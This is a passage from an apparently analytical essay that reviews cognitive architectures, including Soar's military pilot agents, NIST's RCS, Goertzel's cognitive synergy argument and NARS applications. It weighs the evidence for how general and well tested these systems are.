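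TacAir-Soar could already fly simulated aircraft, but it had no knowledge of air traffic control. The team had to interview experts again and wrote four documents covering radio procedure, instrument departures and approaches, and commands sent by data link, which the Navy's air traffic control school reviewed. The aircraft also needed a new flight model, because landing on a ship requires much finer control than a large battle does. With the new model, aircraft sometimes failed to follow commands or wobbled around their target altitude. The engineers traced these problems to faults such as wrong unit conversions and had to rewrite parts of the model.

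When that paper appeared, the Navy had paid for a trainer for one ship, though the system suited every carrier and large amphibious ship. Jones was still working on it in 2004, which suggests that the Navy was still interested, but it is unclear how many ships received it or how often crews used it.

Helo-Soar was meant for the Army, whose helicopter simulators often represented only one aircraft at a time, although Army crews normally fly in pairs or larger groups. The 2004 paper describes initial work on it. The 2015 agents for computer attack and defence were a proof of concept that ran on the Michigan Cyber Range, a network for practising attacks.

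Accelint, a defence technology company, recently bought Soar Technology, which now operates as SoarTech. SoarTech still presents the Soar architecture as part of its work, but its products have moved away from it. Its *ACCEL Suite* (2025) helps armed forces design courses and run lessons that adapt to the student, and it can run on a workstation cut off from outside networks. In 2023 SoarTech researchers won a conference prize for comparing ways to build simulated opponents by behaviour cloning, which trains a program to copy recorded examples of people's behaviour and so avoids much of the interviewing.

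There is no public evidence that anyone used TacAir-Soar itself in 2025 or 2026, but it may still be in use, since armed forces don't announce all the software they run. Its clearest known legacy is a company that still sells training software to the military.

### Cranes and vehicles

RCS, the control architecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the same approach to physical machines. It gives engineers a pattern for writing control software as a hierarchy of computing nodes, with each layer working at its own level of detail.

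Cranes suit this kind of control because the position and tilt of a load describe most of what matters and the possible movements are few. An ordinary crane lets its load swing and twist. NIST's RoboCrane designs hold the load with several cables, and the controller can shift or tilt the load in any direction by winding each cable in or out. *RCS Applications* describes a related project, TETRA, that aimed to add such controls to existing cranes to make them safer and more efficient. TETRA was also a testbed for developing RCS further.

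It is hard to tell how far RCS reached ordinary industry. NIST shows a one-sixteenth scale model of a rail crane for unloading ships at sea, along with ideas for shipboard welding and handling small boats, but these are studies and prototypes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also credit RCS with an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service. That would be the strongest case, since a postal centre has to work every day for people with no interest in architectures, but the brief mention in their survey does not establish how long it ran or how much of it depended on RCS.

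Albus and Barbera's *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development* describes more than 15 years of joint work by NIST and the Army on unmanned vehicles. In the early 1990s NIST developed a way for a vehicle to retrace a route that a person had first driven by remote control. This is a narrow skill, but the vehicle has to do it on real ground with real sensors. Later in the decade NIST, the Army and the German defence ministry extended RCS into 4D/RCS for Demo III, an Army programme of unmanned vehicles.

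### Objections and the builders' reply

The RCS work matters because the most common objection to TacAir-Soar is about perception. The simulator gave the agents ready-made facts, such as the position and speed of an enemy aircraft. The developers were open about this, and chose simulated battles partly because they could study how reasoning skills fit together without paying for cameras and robots.

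They have a reasonable answer for the customer's purposes, because the agent will only ever work in the simulator whose data it reads. Computer networks are close to this case, since their logs and messages are already text and numbers, and the agents of 2015 could use the same scanning tools as real attackers. The answer does not apply to flying a real aircraft, where an agent would face further problems beyond the trouble that the Navy's engineers had with altitude.

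The agents also did not improve with experience, as the human trainees at Mesa did during the week. Instead, programme managers sat in on debriefings between exercises, asked the pilots what they thought of the agents, and used the answers to improve the system. Fixed behaviour can be an advantage in a training partner. An instructor may want to run the same scenario for several crews, and the crews are harder to compare if their opponent changes between runs. Predictable agents are also easier for experts to check against doctrine.

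Jones and his colleagues weakened this reply themselves when they turned to computer security. In 2015 they argued that trainees who will face cunning, adaptive opponents need to practise against opponents like that. They designed their new agents to remember past events and to use Soar's chunking to turn solved problems into new rules. The agents were at an early stage, so the paper is better evidence of what the builders thought was missing than of whether learning supplied it.

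The cost of writing rules by hand is a harder objection to answer. Jones, Wallace and Wessling called the knowledge engineering for Helo-Soar "daunting", even though they could build on TacAir-Soar. They warned that a large system can become too expensive to maintain if its rules are badly organised. The Navy project needed new interviews to cover a new job in the same kinds of aircraft.

The builders' best answer is that the cost is spread over many copies. TacAir-Soar is a general pilot that developers specialise with a briefing and some extra knowledge, so the same rules controlled aircraft on about 700 missions in 1997. Without them, people would have had to control those aircraft. The 2015 design also kept facts such as known attack methods in a separate memory, so instructors could update them without a programmer. The saving depends on demand for many similar pilots, so an organisation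 that needs one agent for an unusual job pays nearly the full cost.

All of these replies rest on the claim that TacAir-Soar should be judged as a training partner, and by that standard it did well. It populated a 48-hour exercise with aircraft, gave human crews allies and enemies they had to take seriously, and led at least one laboratory to ask for more. The claim still needs evidence that crews trained with these agents fly better than crews trained with cheaper software, and the reports from Mesa do not compare the two.

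## The view that the successes are narrow and hand-built

A critic can accept that TacAir-Soar was a good training partner and still doubt that it brought general intelligence any closer. Langley and colleagues write that cognitive architectures are in some ways the opposite of expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's skill in one narrow area. Yet programmers built TacAir-Soar much like an expert system, by interviewing specialists and writing rules for one line of work.

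Some critics blame this way of working. Thórisson (2012), in *A New Constructivist AI*, argues that "constructionist" AI, in which people write each module by hand and then join them, has produced systems that work in limited areas and break easily outside them. He also holds that no architecture at the time combined the features that make natural intelligence general, such as system-wide attention and learning. In a 2014 interview with the research institute MIRI, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he compares the designer to a construction worker and says his group turned instead to systems that construct themselves.

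Most of the evidence for this complaint comes from people who build or catalogue conventional architectures, so someone who doubts the remedy can still accept the complaint.

### Rules cover what their authors foresaw

Programmers write production rules for the situations they foresee, so an agent that has to do more usually needs more rules. TacAir-Soar has over 8,000. Laird noted in 2022 that it and a related set of helicopter pilot agents, both developed in the 1990s, were still the largest Soar systems anyone had built.

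The successes are probably narrow because useful knowledge is scarce. Memory capacity doesn't explain it, since Laird reports that Soar's memories have held millions of rules and facts while the agent still reacted in real time.

Soar's impasses solve only part of the problem, because the work in a substate also depends on the agent's existing rules and other knowledge. And no impasse occurs when a rule matches a situation its author didn't anticipate. In the blocks world, the rule for moving B onto C would still fire if B were a lump of wet clay, because working memory contains no information about what B is made of.

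Soar's developers have never written a large body of everyday knowledge for all agents to draw on, so each new agent starts without the common sense a person would use to catch mistakes. Langley and colleagues made a similar point about the whole field in 2009, writing that even the architectures with the most abilities need "substantial programmer effort" to achieve some of them.

### Perception that starts halfway

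Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that almost half of the architectures in their survey have no vision at all. (Their other figure, that more than half use simulated vision, presumably counts only those that have some.)

Vision can be divided into six steps. A system detects edges, colours and motion, groups them into surfaces, picks out objects, models their shapes, labels them, and works out their positions relative to one another. Simulated vision generally skips the early steps, so an agent developed in simulation has never had to cope with glare or half-hidden objects. To move it to a physical robot, someone has to build the missing steps, often for that robot alone.

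*Evolving Cognitive Architectures* raises the deeper objection that if a designer fixes an agent's symbols in advance, the agent can describe the world only in those symbols, which limits what it can learn. An agent that receives blocks as "red" or "square" will never discover that one of them is cracked unless someone has given it a symbol for cracks. The paper argues that neural networks only partly escape this problem, because whoever chooses the training photographs has already decided what the network should look for.

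Some robot architectures do have good enough vision for outdoor work. ATLANTIS builds a height map of the ground from paired camera images and uses it to find obstacles. RCS uses colour and laser measurements to learn which ground a vehicle can cross. But these systems use vision mainly for driving. CARACaS controls an unmanned boat, and its spatial reasoning is limited to working out how far away obstacles and targets are.

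Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that projects studying reasoning and planning mostly do so in simulation, while projects with physical robots spend most of their planning effort on navigation and movement. This division helps explain why the successes are narrow. A general agent would need both abilities, but few projects have had a reason to build both.

### Starting again with each task

Most architectures in the survey also start afresh with each new skill. The best-known exceptions are Soar's Rosie and Spaun, the eight-task model built in SPA. Langley and colleagues call what is missing taskability, meaning that one agent can carry out many different tasks when told to. They distinguish it from generality, meaning that people can build agents in the architecture for many different tasks and environments. A long list of separate projects is evidence of generality but very little evidence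 of taskability.

Accumulating skills is also hard for technical reasons, which differ between families of architecture. In emergent architectures, new training can damage what the system learned before. In symbolic architectures, each new rule gives the system more to check, so an agent may slow down as it learns. Researchers call this the utility problem, and Langley and colleagues still considered it open in 2009. Laird's figures suggest that Soar has largely overcome it. If so, Soar agents don't accumulate skills mainly because people rarely run one agent through a long series of different jobs.

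Recent work mostly follows the old pattern. Soar's *Publications* page lists papers from 2024 to 2026 on lane changes for self-driving cars, teams of drones, underwater navigation and factory assistance. These papers show that outside groups still choose Soar, which counts in its favour, but each project has its own domain.

### Small tests, private code and no customers

Replicating psychology experiments is the most common way to test an architecture, but these tests are narrow and use small data sets. Modellers also often don't know how much the human participants already knew, so they build an assumption about it into the model. If the model then fits the data, that may be partly because of the assumption.

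The Soar model of the Remote Associates Test, a puzzle about finding a word that goes with three others, shows how much a model's results can depend on prior knowledge. It searches large existing collections of word associations. This is better practice than inventing knowledge to fit, but the model's close match to people still reflects both Soar and the collections.

Other researchers could sort out such questions by running the systems themselves, but only about a third of the architectures in the survey had public code. Published descriptions are a poor substitute because some leave out basic details. Kotseruba and Tsotsos put some architectures in a "no details" group because the papers mentioned vision without explaining how it worked. Other papers claim that a system runs in "real time" without giving any figures.

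Some projects have a fair excuse for not releasing their code, because it runs only on one particular robot, but most don't. The average project in the survey is about 15 years old, so few laboratories could rebuild a system from its papers. Without the code, nobody outside the team can try the system on a task its builders didn't choose, which would be the easiest way to find out how narrow it is.

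The builders don't have much incentive to run such tests either. Laird explains that his group builds agents to test its theories and to find limitations that will suggest new ones, and he describes each agent by the research issue it explored. Several of the recent ones are closely tied to a single doctoral dissertation. This is a sensible way to do science, but it means that an agent has served its purpose once it has demonstrated the idea, whereas a customer would need it to work every day. By contrast, the engineers who adapted the simulated Soar pilots for the US Navy's trainer had to fix aircraft that wobbled around their altitude, because air traffic controllers were going to train with them.

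Calls for more realistic testing were still appearing in 2017, often from the people who had built the systems. They knew about the problem but had to produce the same kind of work as before to publish.

### Laird's marks for Soar

At the end of his introduction to Soar, Laird rates the architecture on abilities he considers important for human-level AI. His ratings are harsher than one might expect from someone who had worked on it for 40 years. "Yes" means Soar agents have the ability to a significant extent, "partial" means some agents have shown aspects of it, and "no" means none has.

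- **Yes (8):** flexible behaviour, pursuit of goals, real-time operation, operation in rich environments, reasoning with symbols, reasoning with images and spatial layouts, use of many kinds of knowledge, and reasoning about the past and future.
- **Partial (5):** language, learning from experience, autonomy within a social community, reasoning about its own reasoning, and emotion.
- **No (2):** a sense of self, and common sense together with the basic knowledge people seem to be born with.

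Laird refers to 16 items, but these ratings cover only 15. The numbering runs to 16 because it skips number 8, one of several items on Newell's original list that Laird left out as mainly biological.

Nine of the items come from Newell, who rated Soar on them in 1990, and the ratings changed only modestly over the next 32 years. Five abilities were rated "yes" both times. Language and social life rose from "no" to "partial", learning fell from "yes" to "partial", and the sense of self stayed at "no". Laird says he is stricter than Newell about learning, so the drop doesn't mean that Soar got worse.

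Laird feels that there are "essential elements that are still missing" from Soar. He writes that an optimist would say it is well past the halfway point, but he is not convinced. He offers two explanations.

One limitation is that his list mostly records whether an ability exists. Soar has several ways of learning, for example, and agents have used them on several tasks, but this doesn't show that these methods are broad enough for every task a general agent would meet. He says many of the items would get "partial" at best by a stricter standard.

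The other explanation, which Laird feels more strongly about, is that Soar agents cannot build up their own abilities. A general agent should be able to start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. Soar's agents do well on specific, well-defined tasks. Rosie goes further by learning tasks from a teacher, but it depends on close guidance and cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. Laird mentions one project, then two years old, that was making progress by having agents learn the effects of their actions from memories of past events.

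These are one insider's impressions, and he did not test them experimentally. They deserve weight mainly because he had good reason to be generous. He also doesn't know whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has supplied the knowledge or because its memories and learning methods couldn't handle it.

### Events outside the design

Three years later, in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) examined what happens when an agent meets something its builders never planned for. (This is Steven Jones, not the Randolph Jones who worked on TacAir-Soar.) They note that an agent can meet endless situations but its builders have limited time and money, so the builders have to make assumptions, such as that a car for North America will drive on the right. Together these assumptions form the agent's design scope.

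The paper describes three ways to leave that scope. In the first, the agent understands the situation but has no action for it, as when a car trained on roads with limits below 100 miles per hour has to go much faster. In the second, the sensors pick up the important information but the agent has no concept for it, as when a camera-based lane-follower first encounters snow. In the third, the sensors cannot pick up the information at all. For example, a car near a volcano whose sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock will treat them the same way when planning its route.

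A Soar agent would probably do best when it has no suitable action, because that causes an impasse, which it can detect. On a snowy road, however, its rules for following lane markings might match a line of slush and steer the car along it without any sign of trouble.

Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for coping with such events. The agent has to survive, since one failure may destroy it. It has to act where many steps are irreversible and its sensors show only part of the situation, and it has to pursue several long-running goals that may conflict. It should react quickly in an emergency and think longer when there is time. It should respond sensibly on the first encounter and carry on with its mission if possible. Afterwards it should adapt its strategies and improve within a few encounters.

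They then compare existing methods with the list and conclude that none meets all eight requirements.

| Method | Example or procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad preparation | Train the agent on a wide range of conditions | No preparation covers everything in an open world |
| Long deliberation | Learn a new model or make a new plan on the spot | There may not be time |
| Default fallback | A drone returns to base | It gives up the mission and learns nothing |
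| Return to the familiar | Head back towards known situations | Going back may be impossible |
| Slow learning | Keep the old behaviour and adjust it gradually | An early mistake may be fatal |
| Choice by type of novelty | Classify the surprise, then pick a response | It ignores how urgent the situation is |
| Planning with a time limit | Plan, then fall back when time runs out | The preset limit may not suit the emergency |

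Wray and colleagues base their own proposal on appraisal theories of emotion from psychology. According to these theories, people quickly judge any situation on a few general dimensions, such as how new and urgent it is, whether it helps their goals, and how much control they have over it. Something unexpected and uncontrollable brings relief if it suits a person's goals and fear or discomfort if it doesn't. Under the proposal, agents would make similar judgements and use them to choose how to make a decision. On the snowy road, an agent would judge the situation new, urgent and hard to control, which would favour slowing down first and working out the details later.

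This would address a weakness of most of the methods in the table, which suit some emergencies and not others. But the paper presents no implementation, so the idea remains a hypothesis. It looks weakest when the problem lies in the agent's sensors or concepts, since a car that mistakes lava for rock would have no reason to judge the situation as new. The dimensions are also part of the design. Wray and colleagues suggest a good test, which is whether an agent can learn in one domain which judgements call for which way of deciding, then use that knowledge in another.

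Researchers outside this group also treat unforeseen events as a basic problem. Holder, Langley, Loyall and colleagues (2025) describe sudden changes that violate an agent's design assumptions as a hallmark of what they call open-world AI. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that designers cannot anticipate all the relevant facts and events, and that combining the discovery of new knowledge with learning from data remains a major challenge.

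### Would more effort and money fix it?

Defenders of architectures can reply that all this reflects a shortage of effort and funding, and part of the record supports them. The largest Soar system came out of a large defence programme that had exercises to prepare for, while later agents were often the work of one or two students. Weak vision also looks fixable. Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised in their survey that so few architectures used deep learning, which was already successful at recognising images. James Boggs is one of the people working on that gap, and has since written a dissertation on combining visual and symbolic reasoning in Soar. Releasing code is easier still, and language models offer a new source of the everyday knowledge that nobody had time to write by hand.

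The design-scope argument seems to answer this reply. If there are endless possible situations and only limited budgets, more money can widen the scope but never complete it. Marron, Pollack and Limonad (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reach the same conclusion for autonomous systems in general. People will keep inventing things, using systems in places their designers never considered, and running into several overlooked events at once.

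However, the argument applies equally to any engineered system, including a neural network trained on enormous amounts of data, so it does not show a weakness specific to cognitive architectures. Marron and colleagues also believe that engineers can use suitable design principles to prepare systems for surprises that the engineers cannot predict. The argument rules out preparing a system by listing every situation it might face, but it leaves open whether an architecture could cope with unlisted ones.

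Thórisson objects more specifically that hand-built modules won't add up to a general system however many people work on them. Soar's history is some evidence against this. Over several decades, its developers added new memories and kinds of learning and got them to work together. One agent learned when to use an action from a single example by combining memories of past events, reasoning about them and chunking. Yet Laird, who knows these combinations well, still thinks something essential is missing.

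More funding could therefore probably fix the weak vision, the private code and much of the poor testing. It is less clear that funding could fix the lack of accumulation. More programmers can write more rules, but forming new concepts without a teacher is still an unsolved research problem, even after four decades of steady work on Soar.

Langley and colleagues proposed measuring an architecture's versatility, meaning how little effort it takes to get it working on a new task. If each new agent took noticeably fewer programmer hours than the last, that would suggest that earlier work was carrying over, and the charge of hand-building would be much weaker. Laird's catalogue of Soar agents has thirteen entries covering about 30 years, but it doesn't give the hours for any of them.

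## The view that a general system cannot be judged by its parts

Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project, thinks critics of cognitive architectures may be wrong to take four decades of modest results as a sign that something is missing. If the parts of a general intelligence become powerful only when they work together, an unfinished system could perform poorly even if its builders are on the right path. Pei Wang, who created the reasoning system NARS, gives a separate reason to distrust test scores, based on how he defines intelligence.

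### Goertzel's argument from cognitive synergy

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines cognitive synergy as several processes controlling the same system and helping one another past bottlenecks. The typical bottleneck is a combinatorial explosion, where the number of possibilities grows too fast to check them all. Goertzel expects each kind of memory (for facts, skills, experiences and so on) to have its own kind of explosion, which the others can help contain.

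Suppose a robot has to find a mug in a strange kitchen. Using logical reasoning alone, it could consider every drawer, shelf and cupboard. With a memory of other kitchens, it might narrow the search to two or three places near the kettle. If the kitchen has no kettle, the memory is no use and the robot has to work out where people would keep mugs.

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel summarises a mathematical version based on "stuckness". Two processes have synergy if each can help the other when it gets stuck, which he expresses as an inequality between costs. Roughly, if process A is stuck and process B might help:

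cost of handing the problem to B + cost of B's work + cost of handing the answer back < cost of A carrying on alone

Someone with two working components could measure both sides. But the inequality explains only why components are better together. It does not explain why a system with most of its components should perform badly, which is what Goertzel needs to answer the critics. That claim comes from an earlier essay. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argue roughly as follows:

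1. With limited computing power, human-level intelligence depends on several components working together.
2. Most of the benefit comes late. In their simplified example, a system needs ten components. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly do anything.
3. For any given task, someone can build a much simpler program that does it better than the unfinished general system.
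4. Any intermediate test will therefore favour narrow programs, and a poor score doesn't show that a general project has gone wrong.

The number ten is only an illustration, and Goertzel and Wigmore expect that many combinations could work. They acknowledge that they have proved nothing.

They expect narrow programs to win because a component of a general system is harder to build, since it has to cope with many other components as well as its own problems. In their own work on OpenCog, fitting a process tightly to the others took more effort than preparing a similar one for use alone.

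The claim that the benefit comes late has less support. Goertzel and Wigmore compare an unfinished system to two-thirds of a human brain, which may not be much use. But people with brain injuries often keep many of their abilities, and an incomplete mind can be measurable. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment and liked the idea of cognitive synergy, wrote that clinicians can reliably measure a brain-injured person's difficulty with planning, though it is hard to tell which of the underlying processes the injury damaged.

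Recent AI models are a problem for the claim that narrow programs always win. Goertzel and Wigmore thought a narrow program might beat tests such as learning to play an arbitrary video game from experience. In ARC-AGI-3, a similar test, a system explores unfamiliar interactive environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra also did well on tests of mathematics and computer use.

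If Astra is an unfinished general system, then unfinished general systems can win intermediate tests. If it is finished, its developers built it through a series of earlier models that were already useful, so the benefit did not come only at the end. Goertzel could reply that Astra is a large bundle of narrow skills, but "narrow" would then include a system that can do many things nobody built it for.

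### Wang's definition of intelligence

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Latapie (2023) uses this definition to introduce NARS in *Scalable Real-time Actionable Insights From Network Telemetry and Video Data*, a talk at a Cisco conference. In *OpenNARS for Applications*, Hammer and Lofthouse explain that the definition requires a system to accept new tasks at any time, work within fixed limits on memory and computing power, and respond in real time. Each step of reasoning must therefore take about the same time, and the system has to forget its least useful knowledge to make room.

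On this definition, a score on a fixed set of problems measures the wrong thing. A programmer who knows the problems in advance can supply the knowledge that the system would otherwise have to acquire, and a system with enough computing power can check every option. A good score may therefore reflect the programmer's understanding or the size of the computer, and is weak evidence of how the system would handle a problem nobody had prepared it for.

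NARS programs treat all their knowledge as uncertain. They track how much evidence supports a statement (w⁺) and how much there is in total (w), and calculate three numbers:

- frequency: f = w⁺ / w
- confidence: c = w / (w + 1)
- expectation: e = c × (f − ½) + ½

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5. One supporting observation gives a frequency of 1, a confidence of 0.5 and an expectation of 0.75, and four supporting observations raise the expectation to 0.9. The expectation never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change it. The first few observations have the most effect, which lets the program act on very little experience.

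Wang's position makes it harder than Goertzel's does to excuse a struggling project, since even an unfinished system should be able to adapt a little. NARS researchers publish tests of this. Hammer and Lofthouse ran two versions of their software on the video game Pong for 24 hours each. The older version took two minutes to learn and hit 2.5 balls for each one it missed. The newer version learned in under ten seconds and hit about 157 for each miss, although its ball moved roughly twice as fast. In another test, the newer version watched a user operate two switches and then operated a third by itself.

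For Wang's purposes, the learning times are more relevant than the hit rates. The newer version also used the same default settings in every example, so its builders didn't tune it for each task. But Pong and switches are small laboratory tasks, and a program that adapts to them quickly could still fail in a setting with far more to learn.

### Could the argument excuse any failure?

In its 2011 form, Goertzel's argument could excuse almost any failure before a system is complete. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry very much about producing compelling intermediate results, but a hopeless design would produce poor intermediate results too. The argument is a reason not to treat weak results as proof that a project is failing, but it is not a reason to believe that the project is succeeding.

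The argument implies one clear prediction, that adding the last few components should produce a sudden jump. Testing this requires a nearly complete system and some agreement that it is nearly complete.

Smaller cases of synergy are easier to check. Suppose an agent scores 40 on some test, 45 with a new planner, 47 with a new memory and 60 with both. The separate gains add up to 12 points but the combined gain is 20, so 8 points come from the two working together. Testing every combination of three components takes eight versions of the agent. Ten components take 1,024 versions and twenty take more than a million, so researchers could never test every combination in a large system. They could still find out whether synergy between a few components is common or rare.

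Goertzel and Wigmore accepted three tests of whether AGI has been achieved: the Turing test (whether a program can pass for a person in a text conversation), a video version of it, and a robot that earns a university degree as a human student would. In a survey for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel again described such tests as relatively straightforward and tests of partial progress as "controversial and problematic". His confidence in tests of completed AGI now looks misplaced, since the AGI Society found in September 2026 that researchers had no generally accepted test for AGI.

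Goertzel was willing to discuss partial progress, and he co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which proposed a practical goal for measuring it. But when readers of the 2011 essay suggested combining many different tests, he replied that the winner would depend on how much weight each test got. That is a fair concern when two systems have different strengths, but it matters little when one system does better on nearly every test, since almost any weighting would put it first.

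In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), Goertzel gave up much of the older position. He considers the objection from synergy, that a system with 20 key mechanisms might perform far better than one with any 19 of them and so could not be validated piece by piece. He answers that a good new component should improve many measures as soon as developers add it, even if it worsens others and hasn't yet reached its full value. A component for slow, careful reasoning, for instance, should help with hard problems at once, though it might delay some quick reactions.

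This makes the theory much easier to test, because a lack of improvement now counts as evidence against a component. Goertzel proposes that developers add one mechanism at a time, compare the new version with the old one under matched conditions, and then promote, park or reject the mechanism. In 2011 he distrusted tests that narrow programs could win. He now wants to train several such programs on each test, to check that it is neither too easy nor too hard and to give the general system something to beat.

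He also says he would be persuaded if the system's weakest abilities improved, the gains held up on new problems, and removing a component showed that it had caused the gain. One impressive demonstration or one narrow benchmark win would not be enough. He concedes that his group does not yet have the tests, and that the mechanisms might fail to work together.

A few months earlier, Goertzel's *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* had said that the big gains come only when all the parts work together. The two statements are compatible if early gains are small and later ones large. He also wrote that human-level AGI could emerge within 12 to 18 months, or just as easily 36 to 48. The longer range runs to about the spring of 2030. This is the closest his view comes to a deadline, although the post was an appeal for partners and investors, and he allowed that progress could be faster.

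### What OpenCog and Hyperon have done

The virtual dog that learned to play fetch came from Novamente, Goertzel's earlier company, and OpenCog grew out of Novamente's software. The dog did learn from a teacher, which counts as a result, but it did so in a simulated world with few objects and few things to do.

OpenCog's most famous appearance was in Sophia, the humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. Sophia's conversations could run on OpenCog, simpler chatbot software, or a script, and audiences had no easy way to tell which they were hearing. Sophia's interviews are therefore very weak evidence of what OpenCog could do.

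In biomedicine, Goertzel and his collaborators have used MOSES, OpenCog's method for evolving small programs, to look for patterns in genetic data. This is a real scientific use, but it doesn't support the case for synergy, because one component did a narrow job mostly by itself. It fits Goertzel and Wigmore's point that narrow tools are easier to put to use.

Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, describe Hyperon as a mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite of their earlier software, based on similar principles. Success with the old software is therefore little evidence of how well the new software works.

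Hyperon's main public milestone so far is its first alpha version, which the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released to developers at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. Its two main parts are Atomspace, a store that can connect different kinds of knowledge, and MeTTa, a programming language for working on that knowledge. Goertzel said that both were now extremely fast and that the framework needed more work. IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025) lists the next steps as quick revisions based on developers' feedback and extra modules for heavier workloads. Neither account includes a task that an agent built on Hyperon had performed.

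A promotional article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, goes further and says Hyperon was supporting game AI pilots, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics by 2025. These may be real projects, but a list of fields doesn't show how well Hyperon worked in them. The medical and robotics work in Goertzel's 2026 appeal was still only planned.

OmegaClaw, a newer system, is further along. This agent combines a large language model with a Hyperon knowledge store, which gives it a longer memory and some logical reasoning. At the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel met many people who were asking groups of AI agents to turn research papers, including his own, into a working AGI. Some were using OmegaClaw, so people outside his team seem to be experimenting with it. He doubts that combining dozens of components at once will work, so he suggests adding them one at a time. His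 team was already trying early versions of that process, but the post gives no scores. A fair trial would also have to compare OmegaClaw with the same language model without Hyperon.

### NARS and the street camera

NARS has a better-documented application. Researchers from Temple University, Cisco and a small British company used it to monitor traffic. *A reasoning based model for anomaly detection in the Smart City domain*, by Hammer, Lofthouse and colleagues, describes how the system worked.

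The video first goes to YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. Separate trackers for people, bikes and cars then link the boxes from frame to frame, so each object keeps its identity. On a data-centre graphics card, detection takes about 30 milliseconds and tracking another 15, which is fast enough for 15 frames a second.

Next, the system lays a grid over the picture and turns each track into short statements in NARS's own language, which NARS receives instead of the picture. In English they might read "object 17 is a pedestrian" and "object 17 is in rectangle 42". Other statements give one of four rough directions, or indicate that two objects are closer than a distance set by the operator.

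NARS then has to work out which parts of the scene are street and which are sidewalk. Two hand-written rules tell it that a car in a rectangle is evidence of street and a pedestrian is evidence of sidewalk, and it chooses the label with the higher expectation. If one pedestrian steps into an empty rectangle, "sidewalk" gets an expectation of 0.75. If four cars then drive through, "street" reaches 0.9 and the label changes. (These figures treat the rules themselves as certain, for simplicity.)

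This small piece of learning is the kind of adaptation Wang has in mind. NARS gets no map of the street, yet it can start detecting anomalies within a few seconds. But where jaywalkers outnumber cars, the rules may favour "sidewalk", and the system would then stop detecting the jaywalking.

Hammer and colleagues also defined the anomalies by hand, in a small ontology (a set of concepts and the relations between them). They planned to cover speeding, loitering, driving against the traffic and several others, but had implemented only two, jaywalking and pedestrians in danger. A pedestrian is jaywalking when on a part of the scene labelled as street, and in danger when a car is too close. The published danger rule does not mention the car's speed, so someone walking past a parked car might trigger it.

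The researchers tested the system in a simulator and on real video. They built the simulator, Crossing, partly to create situations for which they had no real video, and used it to test predictions of where cars would go. The success rate fluctuated at first and then settled, at a level that depended on how strictly they scored predictions that were nearly right. The real video came from Street Scene, a public set of videos from a camera mounted on a building. In these videos, NARS labelled the street, answered questions about who was where, and sent messages about jaywalkers and pedestrians in danger.

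Hammer and colleagues write that the system had "no issue" identifying these cases whenever they occurred in the videos. They don't report how many cases there were, how many the system missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Street Scene came with a procedure for evaluating anomaly detection, so they could have compared the system with other methods. Without these figures, the study shows that the parts work together in real time, but not that the warnings are reliable.

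Neither Wang's definition nor cognitive synergy justifies the missing figures. A city that buys such a system needs to know how often it will be wrong, whether or not that error rate measures intelligence.

### After the street-camera study

There is no public evidence that NARS went into routine use after this study. Hammer and Lofthouse wrote in 2020 that the older version had worked across a large variety of street cameras and that the newer one would replace it in "future deployments". The project's own page (OpenNARS, 2020) lists traffic surveillance with Cisco only as something the software "has been tried for".

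Latapie, the Cisco engineer who worked on the study, summarised several of the company's video projects in his 2023 talk. He reported that a 2018 transport project detected jaywalking, speeding and near misses with more than 90% accuracy. He doesn't explain in his slides how Cisco measured this or whether the project used NARS.

The Cisco project that came closest to routine use was a 2020 product for counting people and recognising faces and licence plates. It had about ten initial deployments and hundreds of interested customers before privacy violations stopped the launch. Latapie's slides describe it as having "no reasoning", so it is not evidence for NARS.

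By 2023 Cisco had a new framework, Deep Vision, that did include reasoning. Latapie reported that it raised results from 65% or less to the 80s, with live testing still under way, but he did not specify what the percentages measured. He also demonstrated an Android app that used NARS with two rules. The app would message a named contact if its camera spotted a fire, and call 911 if it spotted a fire and a person.

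The most carefully tested application is TruePAL, an assistant from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that warns police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews of danger while they drive. Police1, a news site for police officers, reports that the US road safety agency funded it as a study. Like the street-camera system, it puts a neural network and a tracker in front of NARS, and it adds radar. For *TruePAL*, Chow, Huyen and colleagues (2022) worked with the Miami-Dade police to design the test situations.

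Hahm, in *Integrating and Evaluating the TruePAL AI Assistant for First Responders*, reports that the system consistently passed 21 of 25 test cases in a driving simulator. The cases include another vehicle on a collision course and a driver speeding through a red light. They also include a safe drive through a green light, where TruePAL has to stay silent, which tests for at least one kind of false alarm. This is a clear improvement on the street-camera study, although the team wrote the test cases and was still changing the system during testing.

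Hahm left trials in real emergency vehicles to a second phase and expected only the object detector to need much change, since it would have to learn from real images. That may be optimistic, because the team controlled the weather, traffic and sensors in the simulator, and real conditions could introduce errors that NARS had never had to handle.

The newest work is on robots. OpenNARS (2025) announced software that lets NARS control mobile robots, along with a working demonstration. Picking up and putting down objects was planned for the next version.

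## The view that language-model agents have taken over the role

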